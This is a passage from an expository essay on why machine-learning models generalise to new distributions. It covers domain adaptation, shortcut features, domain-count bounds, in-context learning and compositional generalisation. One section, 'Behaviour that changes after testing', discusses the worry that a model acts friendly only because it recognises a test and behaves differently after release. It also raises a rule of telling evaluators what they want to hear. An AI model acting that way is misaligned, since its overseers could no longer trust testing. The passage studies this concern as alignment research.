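A learner given such a map can label each target photograph by a vote among the nearest source photographs in feature space. With enough source data, its error approaches the lowest possible on the target. This works even if source and target have no photograph in common, where the weight ratio is zero and the bounds based on divergence are vacuous.

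The learner still has to pick the right map. Suppose there are two candidates, one that keeps only an animal's shape and one that keeps only the background, and the first is the right one.

| Source photographs | Target photographs | How the learner can reject "background" |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs and cats both indoors and outdoors | Any familiar shapes | Background fails to predict the source labels |
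| Dogs outdoors, cats indoors | Both in front of a studio backdrop | Unlabelled target photographs show backgrounds unlike any in the source |
| Dogs outdoors, cats indoors | Dogs indoors, cats outdoors | Only target labels can reveal the mistake |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that these distinctions are unavoidable. If some map works perfectly well on the source but lacks the other properties, then any learner that succeeds from source data alone will fail on a nearly identical problem, even though a suitable map exists there too. The number of target labels needed in the last row can be small. It depends on a VC dimension, this time of the comparisons "are these two photographs at least as far apart as those two?" under the various maps. If each map selects $K$ features out of $D$, that dimension is at most $K\log D$, much like the $k\log n$ of the sparsity theorem. In both results,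 VC dimension measures the cost of finding the right features. (The results hold for large samples and don't say how much source data is enough.)

In the first row of the table, a varied source rules out a shortcut, as photographs of dogs indoors ruled out the grass rule. This only works if the stable features are good enough on their own, as an animal's shape nearly always is. In the example with $X_1$ and $X_2$, the stable feature leaves a large error, and the unstable one remains useful on every source where it carries any information.

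### Causal models

In that example the stable feature was the cause of $Y$ and the unstable one was an effect. Arjovsky and colleagues think the connection is general, and that we can look for causes by looking for relations that hold in every environment. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a result in the other direction in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). If an agent does nearly as well as possible under a large set of changes to its environment, one can use its choices across those changes to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the variables that matter to its task. The closer its choices are to perfect, the more accurate the model is.

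The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The agent must cope with a very wide range of changes, all of them interventions on the environment's variables, and it learns which change has occurred before it chooses. Its action must not influence the other variables on which its payoff depends, and there must be no single policy that is best under every change. A language model does not meet these conditions by doing well on a few dozen benchmarks. The theorem also derives the causal model from robustness, so it can't explain how pretraining would produce either. It does imply that a system relying only on correlations from one source could not be robust in this strong sense.

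### Do large networks use such features?

A dog can appear anywhere in a photograph, so no fixed set of pixels is enough to tell whether there is one, and probably no small set of weighted sums of pixels is either. If a network has a stable feature for "dog", it computes that feature over many layers. The theorems take the features, or the list of candidate maps, as given, so experiments are needed to find out whether trained networks have suitable ones.

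There is plenty of evidence that networks use shortcut features, which predict the label on the source data but not reliably elsewhere. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz cite studies in which image classifiers relied on surface texture, the background behind an object and people's race. CLIP's dependence on sketches in its training data also suggests that it uses shortcuts. Sketches keep an object's outline, so a model that relied on outline alone should have had little need to train on them.

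Some language models from 2023 and 2024 similarly relied on features that the correct procedure ignores. Their answers to maths problems were affected by irrelevant statements, and their decoding of ciphers was affected by how likely the hidden message was. The models did this despite their low pretraining loss.

A network can contain stable features without relying on them. Teney and colleagues froze tumour detectors and retrained only their last layers. Some of the retrained layers did much better at the new hospital than others, so the frozen networks evidently carried information that worked there. CLIP may also have learned features that don't depend on viewpoint, or its training photographs may have covered more viewpoints.

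It is also unclear whether a large pretrained model should use few features. Chou and colleagues found that the networks with the most compact features did worst on new classes. A model that answers questions about law, cookery and computer code needs many features in total. It could still use only a few for each question, which seems the more promising version of the idea. But the theorem of Aaronson and colleagues applies only if one small set of features serves for every input, so it doesn't cover a model that uses different features for different questions.

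### Behaviour that changes after testing

The sparsity theorem is partly motivated by AI safety. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk to a workshop of the UK AI Safety Institute, Aaronson argues that alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) is from one point of view a problem of generalising to a new distribution. Any model that a reputable company releases will already have given friendly and harmless answers in testing. The concern is that it may have done so because it recognised a test, and may act differently after release. Almost no theorems describe what a model will do on prompts unlike any it was trained on, and he hopes that sparsity or some similar principle could help researchers prove some.

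*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) makes the related argument that two networks can perform equally well on the training set but compute their answers differently, and so may generalise differently. It concludes that standard testing cannot give sufficient assurance about widely deployed systems.

The difficulty has the same form as the puzzle about emeralds. "Be helpful" and "be helpful while there are signs of a test" give identical answers in every test that the model recognises as one. The second rule uses an extra feature, so a learner biased towards sparse rules would tend to avoid it, but we do not know that training large networks produces such a bias. Even if it does, "say whatever the evaluators want to hear" may need no more features than "be helpful". That rule would pass the same tests, and the bias would not rule it out.

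## Can training on many tasks explain success on new ones?

When two rules use equally few features, a bias towards few features doesn't favour either. Training in many different settings might favour one of them, because a rule that works in every setting is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one. Several theories develop this idea by treating each setting, such as a camera, a hospital or a kind of question, as a random draw from a common family. If a new setting comes from the same family, the ordinary theory of generalisation applies, with whole distributions in place of single examples.

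### Domains as examples

*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) studies a family of domains, each a distribution over labelled inputs. A learner receives data from $n$ domains drawn independently from the family and must find one rule that works on nearly all the others. The paper assumes that the hypothesis class contains at least one rule with reasonably low error on every domain, but it doesn't assume that the domains resemble each other.

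Suppose the domains are places where people photograph cats and dogs, and we have only four rules to choose from. The table gives invented error rates for two of the places.

| Rule | Town | Farm |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the animal | 8% | 12% |
| Background | 10% | 45% |
| Size of the animal | 40% | 15% |
| Always "dog" | 50% | 50% |

We call a rule good in a place if its error there is below 20%, and bad if its error is above 30%. We draw places at random, measure every rule's error in each one, and keep the rule whose worst error is lowest. If the shape rule is good everywhere, the rule we keep can't be bad in any place we drew.

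Our rule might still be bad in other places. If a rule is bad in more than 5% of all places, the chance that $n$ randomly drawn places include none of the bad ones is at most $0.95^n$. Three rules besides shape could go undetected like this, so the chance that at least one does is at most $3 \times 0.95^n$, which falls below 5% at $n = 80$. With 80 places, we can therefore be 95% confident that our rule has an error of at most 30% in at least 95% of all places. This holds even if the photographs in a new place look unlike any we collected.

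This argument counts rules, so it doesn't work for an infinite class. Dwork and colleagues replace the count with the domain shattering dimension, which depends on an error threshold $\tau$ and a margin $\alpha$. A class shatters a set of domains if, however we divide the set into two groups, the class contains a hypothesis with error below $\tau - \alpha$ on every domain in one group and above $\tau$ on every domain in the other. The dimension, $D$, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. In the table, $\tau$ is 30% and $\alpha$ is 10%. One of the four rules is good in both places, one only in the town, one only on the farm and one in neither, so the class shatters the pair. Shattering three places would take eight rules, so $D = 2$.

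If the best rule in the class beats $\tau - \alpha$ on every domain by a little, to allow for errors of measurement, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the rule with the lowest worst-case error satisfies

$$\Pr_{\text{new domain}}\big[\text{error} > \tau\big] \le O\left(\frac{D\log^2 n + \log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of domains we need is proportional to $D$. Dwork and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better, although in that proof they use a slightly stricter threshold and sometimes add a few domains to the family.

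The theorem covers a learner that minimises its worst error across domains, but pretraining pools all the data and minimises the average error. These two objectives can favour different rules. Suppose one rule has an error of 30% on every domain, and another has no errors on half of the domains and 50% on the rest. Pooling favours the second rule because its average error is 25%, even though it is no better than a coin toss on half of the domains.

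### VC dimension, one level up

The domain shattering dimension is a kind of VC dimension in which domains take the place of inputs, and the "label" a hypothesis gives a domain is whether it does well or badly there. VC theory normally assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. The theorem that uses this dimension assumes instead that training and test domains come from the same distribution, which allows training and test examples to come from different distributions.

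For a class with VC dimension $d$, Dwork and colleagues prove that $D$ is at most of order $d\log(1/\alpha)$, and that some classes reach this limit. A class that is learnable in the ordinary sense is therefore also learnable across domains. But $D$ can exceed $d$. For example, thresholds on a line have a VC dimension of 1, yet with a margin of 0.001 they can shatter at least seven domains. The labels in these domains alternate along the line, so moving the threshold by one step changes its error from just below 30% to just above it.

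For large networks, the upper limit is as useless as the VC bound was. The larger of the two invented language models had a VC dimension of around 8.4 trillion, so the limit on $D$ would also be in the trillions. The amount of data needed from each domain also depends on the VC dimension $d$. Estimating every hypothesis's error to within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples per domain. For that model, estimating errors to within 10 percentage points would take about 840 trillion examples per domain.

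The true value of $D$ may be far smaller. If no hypothesis's error differs by more than $\alpha$ between any two domains, then $D$ is at most 1, whatever the size of the network. But $D$ is generally as hard to compute as VC dimension.

We can avoid the problem by testing the finished model. If it does well on all 59 domains drawn at random from the family and not used for training, we can be 95% confident that it does badly on fewer than 5% of the family. A model that did badly on 5% or more would have at most a $0.95^{59}$ chance of doing well on all 59, which is just under 0.05. This test works for a network of any size, as measuring source error does, but neither explains why the model succeeds.

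### Inferring the task from examples

Some users label a photograph by the animal in front, and others label it by the larger animal. No fixed rule can suit both groups, but a model could serve both if it first inferred which label the user wanted.

Large language models can perform new tasks through in-context learning, where they infer a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights. For example, a prompt might pair a few words with numbers, such as "Cat" with 10, because C is the third letter of the alphabet, the word has three letters, and $3 \times 3 + 1 = 10$. The model then has to give the number for a new word.

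Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested how many tasks a transformer must see in pretraining before it can learn new ones from examples in its prompt. Each task was a list of eight hidden numbers, $w$. A prompt contained up to 16 examples, each with eight random inputs $x$ and an output $y = w \cdot x + \text{noise}$, and the model had to predict each output from the examples before it. They drew $M$ tasks from a normal distribution and reused them throughout pretraining, with fresh inputs and noise each time. They then tested the model on new tasks from the same distribution.

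A model could solve the pretraining tasks in two ways. It could memorise all $M$ of them and, for each prompt, average them, giving by far the most weight to those that fit the examples best. This gives the lowest possible loss on the pretraining tasks. Or it could use ridge regression, a general method that finds the best-fitting $w$ with a slight pull towards zero. This gives the lowest possible loss on new tasks.

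The difference is easy to see with a single input. Suppose the only pretraining tasks are $y = x$ and $y = 3x$, the noise has variance 0.25, and a prompt contains the examples (1, 2.5) and (2, 5), which come from the new task $y = 2.5x$. The memoriser's estimate of the slope is 3.00, because $y = 3x$ fits the examples far better than $y = x$. Ridge regression gives

$$\frac{1 \times 2.5 + 2 \times 5}{1^2 + 2^2 + 0.25} \approx 2.38$$

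With more examples from the new task, ridge regression would approach 2.5, while the memoriser would stay at 3.

With up to about 64 pretraining tasks, the transformer behaved like the memoriser and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression. The main change came between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (16,384 and 32,768). Training on more data from the same tasks made the model worse at new tasks below this threshold and better above it, where it came close to the best possible performance.

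This is a problem for the argument from scale. Above the threshold, a model that memorised every task would have had a lower pretraining loss than the transformer did. The transformer succeeded on new tasks by not minimising its source error as far as possible. Overlap between old and new tasks can't explain this success either, since the chance that a new task exactly matches one of the $M$ old ones is zero. Something in the training must favour the general method, and Raventós and colleagues suggest implicit regularisation. Weight decay lowered the threshold, which supports their suggestion. Making a small transformer wider or deeper raised the threshold, so a larger model needed more tasks before it stopped memorising.

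The threshold roughly doubled each time the length of $w$ doubled, reaching about $2^{16}$ tasks when $w$ had 32 numbers, whereas the number of tasks needed to cover the whole space grows exponentially with that length. The training tasks therefore didn't have to cover the space for the model to succeed on new ones.

But the new tasks came from the same normal distribution as the old ones and were all linear. Suppose the prompt's examples come from $y = x^2$ instead, say $(-1, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$. Ridge regression on $x$ finds a slope of zero and predicts 0 for every input, so a transformer that had learned ridge regression perfectly would fail on this task. It would have learned to find any linear function, and whether it could do more would depend on what else it learned in pretraining.

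### When the mix of tasks changes

A model's users may also bring tasks from the right family in different proportions. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, proved a guarantee for this case. Their tasks are regression problems of varying difficulty. Easy ones have smooth functions and hard ones have rough functions. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the amount by which a transformer's expected squared error on the pretraining tasks exceeds the lowest that any predictor could achieve. If the true functions never exceed $R$ in size, then the transformer's excess error on the new mix of tasks is at most

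$$4R\sqrt{(\chi^2 + 1)\,\mathcal{E}} \;+\; 2 \times (\text{ideal learner's excess error on the new mix})$$

The ideal learner makes the best possible use of each prompt, given the pretraining mix. The quantity $\chi^2 + 1$ measures the shift. It is the ratio of a task's frequency in the new mix to its frequency in pretraining, averaged over tasks drawn from the new mix.

Only the first term reflects the transformer's errors, and it shrinks as pretraining improves. With $R = 1$, an average factor of 100 and $\mathcal{E} = 10^{-6}$, it is 0.04. Lowering $\mathcal{E}$ to $10^{-8}$ reduces it to 0.004. The result is the argument from scale, stated as a theorem about in-context learning. It closely resembles the weight-ratio bound, but with tasks in place of inputs and a square root that slows the improvement.

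The second term depends on the number of examples in the prompt, $n$. Ma and colleagues prove that for functions of $d$ inputs with smoothness $s$, it falls at least as fast as $n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$, even without the model being given $s$. If the output depends on only $r$ weighted sums of the inputs, $r$ replaces $d$. At that rate, with $s = 2$ and five inputs, dividing the error by ten takes about 178 times as many examples, but only about 18 times as many if a single weighted sum matters. Even a learner given the new mix in advance could not achieve a faster rate.

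These results assume that training finds the best transformer of a given size, which nobody can guarantee in practice. They also require a large enough transformer and enough pretraining tasks, but don't specify how many, and a larger shift raises both requirements. Each pretraining prompt uses a newly drawn task, so the model is never trained on a small, fixed set of tasks like the one that led Raventós and colleagues' transformers to memorise. If the new mix includes tasks that pretraining could not produce, $\chi^2$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. Ma and colleagues accept that fine-tuning may still help in that case, or when the shift is large.

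They also trained a 24-layer transformer on functions of a single weighted sum of five inputs, with 30 examples per prompt. It made smaller errors on smoother functions, and changing the distribution of test functions made little difference. These results fit the theorem, but the problems were much simpler than anything in a web-scale dataset.

### Fewer examples from the target

Developers often fine-tune a pretrained model on labelled examples from the target, and larger pretrained models tend to need fewer of them. Many earlier theories give an error of the form $m^{-a} + n^{-b}$ after pretraining on $m$ examples and fine-tuning on $n$. More pretraining reduces the first term but leaves $b$ unchanged, so it doesn't make each target example more useful.

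In *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026) give conditions under which the exponent itself improves. They split the pretrained model into a feature extractor $g_e$ and a head $g_h$, which turns features into an answer. Fine-tuning leaves both unchanged and inserts an adapter $g_a$ between them, giving $g_h(g_a(g_e(x)))$. They call this "caulking". For example, if the features of clip art of a bed differ from those of photographs of a bed by a rotation and shift, the adapter has to learn only that rotation and shift.

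Suppose an adapter with $J$ adjustable numbers can approximate the required one to within about $J^{-b}$, so a larger $b$ means the required adapter is simpler. If small changes in the features produce proportionally small changes in the head's output, the squared error on the target falls as $n^{-2b/(2b+1)}$ with $n$ target examples, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 takes 1,000 target examples when $b = 1$ and about 320 when $b = 2$. If more pretraining makes the required adapter simpler, it reduces the number of target examples needed.

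This theorem requires a suitable adapter to exist but, unlike the weight-ratio bound, doesn't require source and target to overlap. The improvement with scale depends on that adapter becoming simpler as $m$ grows. Fukuchi and colleagues do not show that any training method makes this happen, and they leave finding one as an open question. The theorem therefore explains why fewer examples are needed with scale only by assuming that the adapter becomes simpler, which is also unexplained but easier to investigate.

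Their own experiments are small. They fine-tuned two image networks on clip art after pretraining on other styles. The larger network, with 68 million weights, did best with a one-layer adapter, whereas the smaller one, with 26 million, needed a deeper adapter. A similar comparison between two image encoders attached to a small language model also fitted the theory. But two pairs of models can't establish a trend, and the experiments varied model size, whereas the theorem concerns the amount of pretraining data.

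### New combinations of known parts

A very large family of tasks can be built from a few parts. For example, six verbs, six adjectives and five nouns make 180 three-word commands. A model capable of compositional generalisation could learn the 17 words and how to combine them, then follow all 180, including commands that were not in its training data.

Zhao and colleagues found almost no generalisation to new combinations in their experiment on chains of letter operations, but they trained their models on only a handful of combinations. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, trained networks on many more. They built each task by choosing up to $K$ modules from a set of $M$ and adding them together in varying strengths. Each module was a table of weights. The sum defined a small network, and a second, ordinary network had to reproduce the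 small network's outputs. With 16 modules, there are 560 ways to choose three, before varying the strengths.

The second network received a description of each task along with the input. As the number of training tasks grew, it got better at tasks that used unseen combinations of modules. Given enough data, larger networks did better than smaller ones. The number of training tasks needed for near-perfect results grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. On unseen combinations of three modules out of 16, large enough networks accounted for 95% to 100% of the variation in the correct outputs. The figure was 97% even when they had to infer the task from examples instead of receiving a description.

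Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a network can approximate every task in such a family with a number of neurons that grows in proportion to $M$, whereas memorising the tasks one by one would require exponentially many. A preference for simple functions would therefore favour the general solution more strongly as the family grew, which may be why training found it. They did not prove that training must find it.

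Success depended on which combinations of modules the training data included. Modules that never appeared in training caused failures, and rare modules lowered performance. Performance also fell when the modules were split into groups that never appeared together. Suppose modules A and B appear only with each other, and so do C and D. Two different families of tasks could then produce identical training data but differ on the combination of A and C, and the learner could not determine which family it was in from any amount of such data.

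*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) reports controlled experiments with images in which compositional generalisation came from the diversity of the data and not from its quantity alone. This agrees with the result of Redhardt and colleagues, who increased the number of different tasks, not just the number of examples of each.

The size of the vocabulary matters too. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) describes a robot that learned to carry out commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun. The robot always trained on a third of the possible commands. With all 17 words, it trained on 60 commands and succeeded on 85.1% of the rest. With four verbs, four adjectives and three nouns, it trained on about 16 commands and succeeded on only 29% of the rest, although it still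 did well on the ones it had practised.

The researchers chose the parts of these families and could count them. Results on more natural material are less encouraging. *-CFQ* (2020), a study of turning questions into formal queries, found that new combinations remained difficult at every training set size, although more data kept helping. Redhardt and colleagues cite several later studies in which models did worse on new combinations than on familiar ones, and scaling them up didn't close the gap. They also note that the underlying parts of real data are unknown, so nobody can check whether a training set connects them properly.

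### Which family do future tasks come from?

All of these theories need a family that contains both the training tasks and the new ones, and for web-scale models nobody can say what that family is. Raventós and colleagues admit that it is unclear how to divide a large collection of text into tasks or measure its diversity. Pretraining includes many millions of domains if we count every website as one, but perhaps only thousands if we count kinds of problem. The guarantee of Dwork and colleagues depends on this number, and we can't tell from the data which count is right.

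The assumption of independent draws is an equally serious difficulty. Dwork and colleagues began with the problem of applying medical research from well-funded hospitals to remote communities. Their theorem would apply if researchers picked hospitals at random from the whole country. But the hospitals that supply data are often the well-funded ones, and researchers may learn little about a rural clinic from a thousand of those. Internet text is similarly biased towards what people choose to write about in public.

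Future tasks aren't random draws from the past either. People stop asking for help with problems that software has already solved, and they try things with a new model that they wouldn't have tried with an old one. Some deliberately look for prompts that make it fail. Applying the same theory another level up, to families of tasks drawn from a larger family, would require a random sample of families.

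The theory is more useful when someone controls the sampling. A company with 2,000 clinics could pick 59 at random, test a model in each, and draw a justified conclusion about the rest, as long as the clinics and their patients don't change much afterwards. The developer of a general chatbot has no comparable list of tasks to sample from.
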